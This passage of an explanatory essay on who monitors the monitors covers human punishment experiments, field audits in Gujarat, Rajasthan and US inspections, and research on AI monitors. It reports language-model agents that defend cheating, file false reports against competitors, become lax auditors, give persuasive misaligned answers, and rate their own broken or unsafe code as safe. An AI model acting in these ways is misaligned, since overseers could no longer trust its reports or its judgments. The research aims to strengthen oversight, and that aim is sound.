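Contributions were lowest, at 10.3, when players saw only the fines on themselves and could immediately retaliate against whoever had imposed them. They were highest, at 18.3, when players could see every fine, past and present, and respond to any of them. Compared with the versions that had no second layer, the increase is statistically solid. The drop is weaker evidence, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. But Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) and Nikiforakis (2008) had also found that cooperation fell when players could punish only those who had punished them. Kamei and colleagues add that cooperation rose in another version of the 2007 experiment, where players had full information and could punish anyone.

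Players retaliated in all the versions that let them trace fines, but the visibility of fines changed whom they retaliated against. In the most successful version, only 5.6% of fines on players who had contributed less than the punisher provoked retaliation. Fines on players who had contributed at least as much as the punisher drew about 15 times as much retaliation per point as fines on lower contributors. In the least successful version, fines on lower contributors drew somewhat more retaliation per point than other fines. Kamei and Putterman conjecture that seeing all the fines showed players whom the group considered it legitimate to punish.

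There was little evidence that anybody punished non-punishers. Some players who had not punished were fined in the later stage, but in most of these cases the fine was a delayed punishment for contributing little. The second layer therefore improved cooperation without the punishment of non-punishers that Henrich and Boyd's theory requires. The threat of being punished for laxity may still have influenced players who never were, and counting fines cannot rule this out.

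The late fines also suggest that players feared retaliation. In the version with full information but no display of past rounds, players could not see who had fined them in the last stage, so punishers were safe from retaliation there. About 72% of the total cost of punishment fell in that stage. An auditor who expects to work with the same colleagues for years has a similar reason to keep quiet about their lapses unless the report can be anonymous.

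When players saw only the fines on themselves, they also contributed much more if they had to wait until after the next round of contributions to retaliate (16.5 points rather than 10.3). Players in real groups seldom stop work to settle a feud, and Kamei and Putterman think that returning to the common task gives people time to calm down.

### Letting a fund do the punishing

With a punishment fund, nobody has to confront a lax colleague personally. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen et al., 2012) compared such funds with individual punishment in groups of five. Players could pay 0.5 tokens in advance into a fund that took 1 token from each cheat. When the fund also fined players who had not paid into it, cooperation rose significantly, but the fines reduced total earnings. When players punished individually, letting them also punish those who had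 not punished did not significantly change cooperation or earnings. Given a choice, more players used the fund than punished individually, and the difference was larger when the fund fined non-payers.

Traulsen's fund could fine everyone in full even if only one player had paid. *Does the order of punishment matter?* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2017) gave the fund a limited budget and tested whom it should fine first. Groups of four students played for 15 rounds. In each round, a player received 20 tokens for a common project and another 9 that could go into the fund. The fund fined the worst offender first, then the next worst, and so on until it ran out of money.

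In the first experiment, with 172 students, each token in the fund took one token from an offender. Players paid far more into the fund when it fined non-payers first or fined only non-payers. Cooperation was high only when the fund fined non-payers first and cheats second. A fund that fined cheats first had too little money left to make players pay into it. In the second experiment, with 116 students, each token in the fund took three from an offender, and the order of fines made no difference.

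A simplified version of the game explains the difference. Suppose four people each have one token, which they can keep or pay into a fund that fines only non-payers. If each token in the fund takes one token from a non-payer, a player does better by paying only when all three others pay, but if it takes three, two others are enough. The same boundary, 1 / (1 + k), separates punishers from lax investors in the trust game. Everyone is better off matching the majority, and paying also removes any risk of a fine from the fund.

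The students did well under these rules, but a computer imposed the fines. The experiments therefore show that people will pay into a system that punishes laxity, but not that they will punish laxity themselves. Cooperation was higher when the fund fined non-payers first than under the opposite order, but group earnings did not differ significantly.

### Punishment in trust games

Experiments on the trust game itself have mostly tested whether investors trust more when they can punish the trustee. In *Carry a big stick, or no stick at all*, Calabuig, Fatas and colleagues (2016) had 96 students in Valencia play eight single-round trust games, four with punishment and four without. In the games with punishment, investors could pay 1 unit to take 3 from the trustee. Each player started with 10 or 40 units, and the table shows the share of their money that investors sent.

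| Investor starts with | Trustee starts with | Sent without punishment | Sent with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 24% | 22% |
| 10 | 40 | 27% | 26% |
| 40 | 40 | 15% | 14% |
| 40 | 10 | 11% | 20% |

Punishment made a significant difference only in the last row, where the investor was richer. Sending money leaves the investor with less to punish with and makes the trustee richer, so a given fine matters less to the trustee. An investor who sends all 10 units to a trustee with 40 has nothing left to punish with, while the trustee now holds 70. An investor with 40 who sends 10 units to a trustee with 10 still has 30, and could wipe out the trustee's 40 by spending about 13.

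Even the effect in the last row depended on the order of play. Rich investors who started with the power to punish cut what they sent to poor trustees from 27% to 8% after losing it. Those who gained the power halfway through did not send significantly more. In the other three rows, introducing punishment halfway through reduced trust. Calabuig and colleagues take this as a sign that a weak threat can displace goodwill.

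Trustees generally returned more when investors could punish them. The exception was when the investor was rich, in which case punishment increased trust but did not make trustees more honest. Calabuig and colleagues also review earlier experiments, which found that trustees may return less when investors threaten them with fines too small to make cheating unprofitable.

The investors in Sun and colleagues' model have none of these difficulties, because they can always punish, however much they have lost. Nobody in the Valencia experiment could punish an investor for failing to punish a dishonest trustee, so the experiment does not show whether people would reach a state in which investors punish one another's leniency and trustees are honest.

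### Why the results differ

The participants' role accounts for part of the disagreement. Kiyonari and Barclay's participants, like Kamei and Putterman's, played the cooperative game themselves. A non-punisher in such a game may well have contributed generously, so fining that player may well hurt a cooperator. The observers in the British and Indian experiment only decided on punishments, so their peers could judge them only by those decisions, as is also true of a professional auditor.

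Observers also knew exactly what a cheat had done and how much each peer would spend on punishing it, whereas a real auditor's colleague usually sees only the finished report. Observers could not suffer retaliation, because the experiment ended after the second layer. Kamei and Putterman's players had good reason to fear it, since for most of the game they had at least seven more rounds ahead of them.

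The experimental design may inflate the rates. Observers went through 30 screens, and on each one they could only punish a peer or leave the peer alone. Kamei and Putterman warn that some participants may feel they should do something when punishing is the only action on offer, although doing nothing is free. However, the 55% rate counts every peer who punished less than the observer, including those who punished the cheat fairly heavily, so observers might punish complete inaction more often.

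The models assume that punishers always fine the lax, but people did so in only about half of cases even in favourable conditions, and in some experiments hardly at all. If every punisher in Sun and colleagues' game fined lax investors half the time, the punishers' costs and the fines would both halve. Punishers would still need a majority to displace lax investors, and would displace them more slowly. A mix of people who fine the lax and half-punishers, who never do, would be more damaging. Punishers in the model also never fine the wrong person, whereas about a quarter of observers in the experimental groups with a second layer were willing to fine a cooperator.

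In another respect, people are better overseers than the models assume. In Sun and colleagues' game, other players do not imitate a lone punisher. Yet 83% of British participants who were the only observer of a stranger's cheating gave up money to punish it, even though they gained nothing and nobody could punish them for refusing. A group of such people would not have to build up a majority of punishers from nothing.

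Whether they would keep it up is less certain. Kamei and colleagues explain their results with a model in which people dislike departing from what others do. An observer whose peers spend m points on average chooses the amount p that minimises

p + φ × (p − m)²,

where φ measures the wish to conform. The best choice is

p = m − 1 / (2φ),

which is always a little below the average. With φ at 0.5, each observer spends 1 point less than the others. If observers kept adjusting to one another in this way, an average of 4 points would fall to zero in four rounds unless something penalised those who fell behind. The British figures fit the first step of such a decline. Lone observers punished exploiting cheats 95% as often as the players expected, while groups of three did so only 55% as often without a second layer and 80% as often with one.

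The observers in Kamei and colleagues' experiment decided only once, so it could not show whether a decline would follow. Kamei and Putterman's best groups kept contributions high for 15 rounds with hardly any punishment of laxity. That is short compared with the simulations, in which Axelrod's metanorm lasted for 100 generations but usually collapsed later.

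## Experiments with language-model agents and auditors

In the experiments with people, observers who did not risk retaliation punished laxity about half the time. Many monitors of AI systems are language models, which learn from human text but don't necessarily share human habits. Researchers have had such models play similar games and have trained one model to audit another.

### Whether models punish non-punishers

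*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapted Axelrod's simulation for seven copies of GPT-4. Each agent took a test worth about 50 points and could cheat to gain about 30 more. The agents then saw all the scores, learned who had cheated, and took turns discussing the results. A speaker could give up 20 points to take 90 away from another agent. The prompt told each agent how bold and how vengeful to be.

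Groups of very bold and very vengeful agents punished the most, but their ten runs differed widely. In two runs, nobody punished anyone. In two others, nearly everyone cheated, and agents punished those who had punished cheating, on the grounds that the punishers were disrupting order. In two more, cheats retaliated against honest agents who had punished a fellow cheat.

Horiguchi and colleagues report that metanorms emerged from these conversations. However, they don't count how often agents punished someone for sparing a cheat, and they apply the word "metanorm" to the punishment of punishers, which is antisocial punishment and the opposite of what Axelrod meant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models punish laxity and better evidence that they may defend cheating once it is common, although this happened in only two runs.

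Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, told some agents to punish others for failing to punish cheats. Eight agents running Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, played a game in which groups of four split a restaurant bill, so anyone who ordered the expensive meal passed part of its price to the others. "Moralists" ordered the cheap meal and punished both cheats and agents who didn't punish them. Some of the other agents punished only cheats, some punished nobody, and the rest cheated until someone punished them. The agents followed these instructions very reliably.

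After each of ten rounds, an agent compared its score with another's and switched to the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−difference)),

so an agent one point behind switched 73% of the time. When the prompt left the size of the fines to the model, the initial cheats' strategy took over. When each point spent on a fine took 3 or 6 points from the target, moralists and half-punishers displaced it. Both survived in two of these four runs. As in the trust game, they earn the same once nobody is lax, and ten rounds are too few to show which kind would last.

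Models seem less likely to give up something of their own to punish others when nobody assigns them the job. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes 30 runs in which agents discussed what rules their group should have. They often proposed penalties, but only ones that the simulation or an overseer would impose. They never proposed that agents punish one another at a loss to themselves. People in the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues also preferred a punishment fund to punishing others individually, but they had to pay into the fund.

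When a game does offer costly punishment, models may use it badly. In a public goods game in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), they punished the wrong players, and punishment didn't increase cooperation for models of any size tested. The fines an agent received had almost no correlation with those it imposed in the next round, so the agents weren't retaliating as people do.

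### Comparing agents with people

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) checked simulated punishers against human data. They used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to repeat a 2016 experiment by Jordan and colleagues. In the experiment, an observer sees a player keep all of $10 instead of sharing it, and can pay $2 to take $6 from that player. A newcomer then learns what the observer did and plays a trust game with the observer as trustee.

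| | People | Simulated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money entrusted to punishers | 62% | 50% |
| Share entrusted to non-punishers | 45% | 41% |
| Share returned by punishers | 45% | 55% |
| Share returned by non-punishers | 37% | 45% |

Nobody could fine an observer for doing nothing, but newcomers trusted such observers less, which was a mild penalty. Judging by the averages, this left human non-punishers with about 0.86 times the newcomer's starting money after the tripling, compared with about 1.02 times for human punishers. Simulated punishers and non-punishers both kept about 0.67 times the starting money, because the punishers gave back what the extra trust had brought them.

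The researchers also had to adjust the simulation to match human behavior. Every simulated observer punished when given no description of an individual background and personality, but with these descriptions, 64.8% punished in public and 48.9% in private. The drop in private is a prediction about people that Cross and colleagues did not test. Newcomers distinguished punishers from non-punishers only after the researchers prompted them to consider what kind of person the partner was.

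Anagnou and Salge (*In Search of Machine Normativity*, 2026) object to this style of experiment. Experimenters tell the agents what they can gain or lose, and often tell them to maximise their payoffs. The results then follow largely from those payoffs, as older mathematical models predict. Such experiments show that models can sustain a norm when somebody gives them a stake in it, but not what they would have at stake in a job where nobody assigns payoffs. Anagnou and Salge propose removing the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another, to see whether the behaviour disappears. They also advise measuring actions rather than words, since an agent may apologise for a lapse without changing what it does.

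The objection matters less for a deployed monitor, because its developer also decides what to tell it and what to reward in training. A developer who wants monitors to report other monitors that are lax can instruct them to, and the results with Llama-3 agents suggest that this can work. Instructing them is safer than hoping they will learn to report without being told, but someone still has to check that they comply.

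Agents can also misuse the power to report others. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated competing agents that could report one another for breaking rules. Half the agents were badly behaved, in some runs because they had earlier been trained on unrelated harmful examples. In two of the three settings, these agents filed many false reports against competitors. When every reported agent was removed, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. The remedy that worked most consistently gave less weight to reporters with a record of false reports and penalised each further false report more heavily. None of the remedies penalised lax agents, which saw a violation but did not report it.

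### Models as regulators, developers and users

In Alalawi and colleagues' theory, users can make enforcement profitable by adopting AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, gave the same payoffs to language models playing one user, one developer and one regulator. They used GPT-4o in some games and Mistral Large in others.

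In single-round games, conditional trust made GPT-4o agents more trusting as users and more compliant as developers and regulators, even when a regulator lost more by enforcing the rules than it gained when a user adopted AI. With Mistral Large, conditional trust had the opposite effect. Users refused AI, developers ignored the rules and regulators did not enforce them. For ten-round games, Buscemi and colleagues conclude that users played by either model generally withheld trust when it depended on the regulator's reputation, although their account of Mistral Large's games is more mixed.

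The payoffs explain part of this. Suppose that enforcing lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.5. If the user trusts, the developer complies and the regulator enforces, they earn 4, 3.5 and 3.5 respectively, and none of them gains by changing strategy. But if the user always refuses AI, a developer who complies and a regulator who enforces each lose 0.5, so distrust is stable too. A developer gains by complying only if the chance of meeting both a willing user and a strict regulator exceeds one third.

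In the evolutionary model, a distrustful population can become trusting. Users who would trust a good regulator lose nothing while all regulators are lax, so they can become common by chance, and enforcement then benefits regulators. Three agents that each choose once, without talking, have no such process. They have to guess what the others will do, and a pessimistic guess leads to the bad outcome.

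Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the pessimism comes from training data in which people express distrust of regulators and developers. They also mention that models may handle the calculations poorly, but they tested neither explanation. The two models reacted in opposite ways to the same incentives, so a government could not rely on an incentive designed for human regulators to work on an AI system doing the same job.

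### A game between a solver and its auditor

Developers can also change a model's behaviour through training. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game between a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to have an answer checked. The rewards in this game are training signals that make a behaviour more or less likely.

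The solver can give an aligned answer or a misaligned one, such as a persuasive guess. A misaligned answer brings it an extra benefit Ω, which stands for whatever earlier training has made attractive about such answers. The solver also receives r_A, unless an audit exposes a misaligned answer, in which case it receives the lower amount r_M. If the auditor checks a share p_audit of answers, misalignment costs the solver p_audit × (r_A − r_M) on average. The solver is indifferent when this equals Ω, which means when

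p_audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

The auditor pays r_audit for every audit. It earns r_catch if the answer turns out to be misaligned and loses r_fp if the answer was fine. Auditing therefore breaks even when the share of aligned answers is

p_align = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp).

These two shares form the game's mixed equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing how often it takes each action. For example, let r_catch be 1, r_fp 0.5, r_audit 0.1, Ω 0.2 and the solver's penalty gap, r_A − r_M, 1. The table shows the equilibrium for these values and what happens when one of them doubles.

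| | Aligned | Audited | Misaligned and unaudited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| Solver's penalty gap doubled | 60% | 10% | 36% |
| Auditor's reward for a catch doubled | 76% | 20% | 19% |
| Auditor's penalty for a false alarm doubled | 45% | 20% | 44% |

Doubling the solver's penalty gap does not improve alignment, because the auditor then needs to check only half as often for the same deterrent effect. More misaligned answers also go undetected. To make the solver behave better, a designer has to change the auditor's rewards.

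The equilibrium is not always stable. If the solver becomes more than 60% aligned, audits lose money and the auditor cuts back, which starts the same cycle of enforcement and violations that bounties start in Alalawi and colleagues' model.

### Who adjusts the auditor's rewards

Agarwal and colleagues respond by changing the rewards as training proceeds. A person first sets a value for each outcome. In their example, a correct answer that the auditor does not flag is worth 1, a caught error 0.5, a refusal to answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed error −1. A program called the controller then chooses among eight sets of rewards for the solver and auditor. It trains both models for a while, uses the person's values to score the results on new problems, and chooses again.

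The auditor's overseer is thus a program that serves a table written by a human. This works because the task is programming, where tests show which answers are wrong.

The researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver either wrote a program or declined, and the auditor either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or declined. The table gives wrong programs as a share of all responses on fresh problems.

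| Training method | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| At the start of training | 61.9% |
| Controller adjusts both models' rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards for being right or wrong | 60.8% |
| Fixed rewards for each detailed outcome | 59.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to attempt some problems. When the researchers forced the trained solver to attempt every problem, it failed on 58%, not far below the 61.9% at the start, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. It declined sensibly, since it failed on 86% of the problems it would have skipped. On a separate set of 400 problems, it gave wrong answers 57% of the time, compared with 84% for the solver trained with fixed right-or-wrong rewards, but it also solved fewer problems. Each method had only one training run, so luck may account for some of the differences.

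With fixed rewards for each detailed outcome, training unintentionally produced a lax auditor. At a check midway through training, it declined to test 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left the auditor with too little to gain from inspecting. But about 60% of the solver's responses were still wrong at the end, so the rewards probably made auditing unattractive even when errors were common.

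Most tasks have no tests that settle who was right. For these, Agarwal and colleagues propose that a judge, perhaps a human, review every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of those it passes. The auditor can then lose reward for errors it let through, which is a form of second-order punishment.

The rarer errors are, the larger that loss must be. Suppose a careful check costs the auditor 0.1, always finds an error when there is one, and earns 1 when it does. If 5% of answers are wrong, checking loses 0.05 per answer on average. An auditor that passes everything without looking is caught only when an answer is wrong and the judge reviews it. If the judge reviews 10% of passed answers, that happens once in 200 answers on average, so the penalty must be more than 10 to make checking worthwhile. If only 1% of answers are wrong, the penalty must be more than 90. Planting some wrong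 answers would keep the necessary penalty low.

### Judges that favour their own work

Incentives can't make up for a monitor that misjudges what it sees. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found that the models tend to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies they took it themselves.

In one test, models wrote changes to computer programs and then rated how likely each change was to be correct. When they rated changes in a fresh conversation, they scored a working change above a broken one in 99% of comparisons. This fell to 89% when they rated a change in the same response in which they wrote it. Ratings rose most for broken changes, which are the ones a monitor most needs to judge accurately. In another setting, models became five times as likely to approve unsafe code.

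Telling a model that it had written something did not by itself cause the bias, and letting it reason more did not reliably remove it. The bias was weak or absent when other models or people had produced the work. Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples from other sources, which will overstate how well a monitor checks its own actions. Showing the action to the monitor in a new conversation avoids much of the problem.

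Models may also show some favouritism towards related models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025), cited by Khullar and colleagues, found that models prefer the output of models from the same family. In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025), described by Anagnou and Salge, models choosing between descriptions of products, papers and films picked those written by models more often than people did. Both results concern preferences for text, though, and neither shows that a model would excuse misconduct or overlook another monitor's failure to check.

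### Judges that make the same mistakes

A developer could instead have several models check the same work and treat disagreement as a warning. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

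If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent judges. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. At the same correlation, no number of extra models could bring the panel above 1 / φ, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Nine judges as accurate as these models but with independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli found similar results on two other sets of sentences and on a task of choosing the better of two responses. People disagree about many of the sentences, so monitors looking for obvious misconduct might err less often, but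 their errors still might not be independent.

Discussion among the judges could make matters worse. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Bito and colleagues (2026) in which models voted after hearing simulated colleagues argue for the other option. Five of the six models tested yielded more often when their name was on the ballot or when they would keep working with the same colleagues.

Shared errors also limit what second-order punishment can do. Suppose a developer penalises any monitor that disagrees with the majority. In Kohli's data, the majority was wrong on 28% of items. On about 5%, all nine models were wrong, so no model would have been penalised. On the other 23%, at least one model was right and would have lost reward for disagreeing. Training with this rule would teach accurate monitors to copy the majority's mistakes. A developer can avoid this by scoring monitors on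 cases with known answers, such as planted errors.

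## Field evidence on auditors and inspectors who are checked

A lax monitor looks like a diligent one until somebody finds a violation that it missed. Suppose that checking an item costs the monitor c, that a share v of items contain a violation, and that an overseer re-checks a random share q of them. A diligent monitor catches everything. A lax one passes everything unseen, which saves c per item, and pays a fine F whenever a re-check turns up a violation. Diligence pays only if

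q × v × F > c.

Suppose one item in 1,000 contains a violation and the overseer re-checks 5% of items. The fine F must then be more than 1 / (0.05 × 0.001), or 20,000, times the cost of a check. If a check takes $10 worth of an inspector's time, F must exceed $200,000.

Suppose the overseer also slips in test cases with known violations, which make up a further 2% of items, and scores every one. The fine then only has to exceed about 50, or $500 for the same inspector.

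| What the overseer does | Chance per item of exposing a lax monitor | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-checks 5% of items | 0.005% | 20,000 |
| Re-checks every item | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Re-checks 5% and plants a further 2% | about 2% | about 50 |

Because checking costs 1 here, the last column is also roughly the average number of items a lax monitor passes before somebody exposes it. Re-checking every item helps much less than planting a few violations, because the re-checks have so few violations to find.

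### Planted tests

A monitor could escape these fines by flagging every item. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) addresses this problem with the example of a restaurant owner who hires someone to compare the till with the night's bills. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, the employee can report one without counting, but if she pays a flat wage, the employee has no reason to count. Rahman proposes that the owner occasionally take money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays only if the employee reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if the employee reports none.

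The tests don't work if they are too rare. If the owner takes money on 1% of nights, an employee who always reports that the till is correct still collects 99% of the wages, so counting is worthwhile only if the nightly wage is more than 100 times the cost of counting. If the owner takes money on 20% of nights, the wage has to be only more than five times that cost. Rahman acknowledges that the scheme can also fail if somebody who knows about a test tips off the monitor.

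Airport baggage screening is one of Rahman's examples. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) superimposes pictures of guns and explosives on X-ray images of real bags, and screeners who spot too few of them have to retrain. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, found that TSA had switched the pictures off for an extended period on some new X-ray machines because the software was incompatible. It also found that nearly 14% of airports sent no results to headquarters in 2013, and that headquarters had no regular procedure for checking for missing results.

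TSA tests its screeners by sending people through checkpoints with banned items. Local staff ran these tests and had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. Local managers had little reason to mind, since a recognised tester only improved the airport's score. When a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than in the local tests. TSA officials told GAO that the gap narrowed after headquarters began discussing the contractor's findings with local directors.

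GAO withheld the detection rates from its public report, so the report does not show whether planted pictures make screeners more attentive. The pictures clearly did not make the checkpoints secure, since screeners missed mock weapons and explosives more than 95% of the time in separate undercover tests described in the Washington Free Beacon's *Johnson Touts Improvements at TSA, But Problems Persist*. Those tests also probed the equipment and procedures, whereas a planted picture tests only whether somebody is watching the screen. HSToday, a security news site, reports that a later GAO review found TSA better at running covert tests but not yet fully able to fix the weaknesses they exposed.

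### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Planted cases are less necessary for re-checks when violations are common. Violations were common in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must submit a yearly audit by a firm they choose and pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than it usually cost to collect the required samples, so auditors were presumably making up some of the readings.

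The researchers and the state's pollution regulator ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Teams from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure 20% of the readings. In the second year, these auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

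Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest firms.

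Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The difference shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped, because a few plants in the comparison group were extremely dirty, but Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because honest audits deterred only the pollution that the regulator was willing to punish severely. The regulator usually threatened closure or cut off the electricity when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but seldom when it was just over.

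The trial introduced its reforms together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the money mattered. But the least accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees less per audit than the most accurate, while measuring properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring. On those figures, paying for accuracy would not have been enough on its own to make honest auditing profitable. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors also feared losing their place in the scheme or their licence.

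Auditors in Gujarat had to report numbers, and a re-measurement can expose an invented number even at a plant with no violation. If it always does, diligence pays whenever the share of readings re-measured times the fine exceeds the cost of checking (q × F > c), regardless of the violation rate. With 20% of readings re-measured, a fine of more than five times the cost of checking is enough. An AI monitor that had to report measurements, rather than only a pass or a fail, would be easier to check for the same reason.

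### Nurses in Rajasthan

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results might fade if the people who re-measured pollution began to collude with the auditors. Something similar happened in a scheme to make nurses come to work in the neighbouring state of Rajasthan. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) report in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* that an earlier survey had found the rural health posts closed 56% of the time, mostly because the nurse was absent.

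A local charity, Seva Mandir, installed tamper-proof time clocks, and nurses had to stamp a register three times on each monitored day. The charity sent the records to the government health administration. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month was to lose pay for every absence, and to be suspended if it happened a second month. Nurses could claim an exemption for official duties elsewhere, and their supervisors were supposed to verify these claims.

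Unannounced visits to posts with a single nurse showed how often nurses were present on Mondays, the monitored day:

| | Monitored nurses | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |

This decline was not visible in the official records. Unexcused absences did not increase, but exempt days and reports of broken clocks did, and some of the clocks looked as if they had been thrown at a wall. The supervisors let the exemptions stand and would not show the researchers their own lists, but Banerjee and colleagues established that the number of official meetings had not risen.

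Seva Mandir was already sending the district's chief medical officer graphs of the growing number of exempt days, so better information would not have saved the scheme. Health officials could hardly refuse an idea that came from the head of the district, but they had to deal with the nurses' complaints. Allowing the exemptions kept the nurses quiet without openly cancelling the scheme. Patients did not press for the nurses to be present. Most people had already turned to private healers, and the number of patients at the posts did not rise when the nurses were there.

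Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, models this weakness as a chain of guardians without ethical motives. Each watches the next, and any two neighbours can strike a deal to avoid a punishment. Monitoring then fails unless rewards or punishments can be unlimited. The nurses and their supervisors were neighbours of this kind. Seva Mandir had earlier used a similar system in its own schools, where it halved teachers' absences, and Banerjee and colleagues describe that effect as much more lasting. Because the charity ran those schools, it did not depend on another organisation's supervisors to apply the penalties.

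### Inspectors of financial auditors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges also hire and pay their own auditors. Under a 2002 law, a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditors' work. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and publishes the results.

The table shows how often inspectors found that one of the Big Four firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) had approved a company's accounts or financial controls without enough evidence. The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, and the latest come from Flook's (2026) *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

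| Inspection year | Deficient audits |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The published rate of deficient audits fell by 60% from 2024 to 2025. This would happen if inspectors were equally strict in both years and the actual rate fell by 60%, or if audits were no better and inspectors missed or dropped 60% of the deficiencies they would have reported a year earlier.

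*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a commentary on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds that chance explains the latest drop at 1 in 14,000 and suggests that the PCAOB may have been lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can contest draft findings in private, and the PCAOB published no study of the improvement, although it had published one the year before. The commentary acknowledges that its suspicion is speculative because the process is confidential.

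The rate was 12% as recently as 2020, which makes 8% a little less surprising. Inspectors still faulted about a third of the audits they examined at each of the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, so they had not stopped finding problems, although they could have been lenient with the Big Four alone. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that inspectors concentrate on selected audits and risk areas, so results may not be comparable from year to year.

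Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would show whether the board had removed findings. The CLS Blue Sky Blog commentary points out that companies' audit committees can ask their auditors for this information, and that Congress could probably demand it. But the drafts would not reveal an inspector who had stopped looking for problems. To find one, a separate team would have to re-inspect a sample of the same audits, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings. It is also hard to tell from these figures whether inspection improves audits, because the PCAOB inspects every large firm and leaves none for comparison.

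### Outside payers instead of peers

All these arrangements need an outsider with authority over the monitors' pay, licences or training, and a way to observe what the monitors miss. Monitors who punish their peers, as in the model by Sun and colleagues, lower their own payoffs and do worse than lax monitors unless punishers are in the majority.

The colleges in Gujarat had no such disadvantage, because they were paid to re-measure and never competed with the auditors they checked. False reports fell sharply even though the old system was largely corrupt, and no auditor had to punish another. Payment from outside can therefore work even when nearly everyone starts out lax, a situation in which peer punishment would fail. The accuracy pay resembled the vigilant incentive proposed by Bova and colleagues, but it relied on a sample of re-checks instead of a government that discovers every miss.

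An outside payer needs a reason to keep the checks going. In Gujarat, researchers raised the money and wanted accurate data for their study. Rajasthan's health officials controlled the penalties but had no comparable reason to enforce attendance. A law requiring AI developers to commission audits would recreate Gujarat's old system if developers chose and paid their own auditors and nobody re-checked the work.

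## Who checks the monitors of AI systems in 2026

In 2026, AI companies pay for most of the checking of their own systems, much as the inspected companies did in Gujarat before the trial. AI models review what other AI models do, employees examine what the reviewing models flag, and outside evaluators review some of the company's conclusions. Governments are beginning to require audits and run their own evaluations.

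### The developers' own monitors

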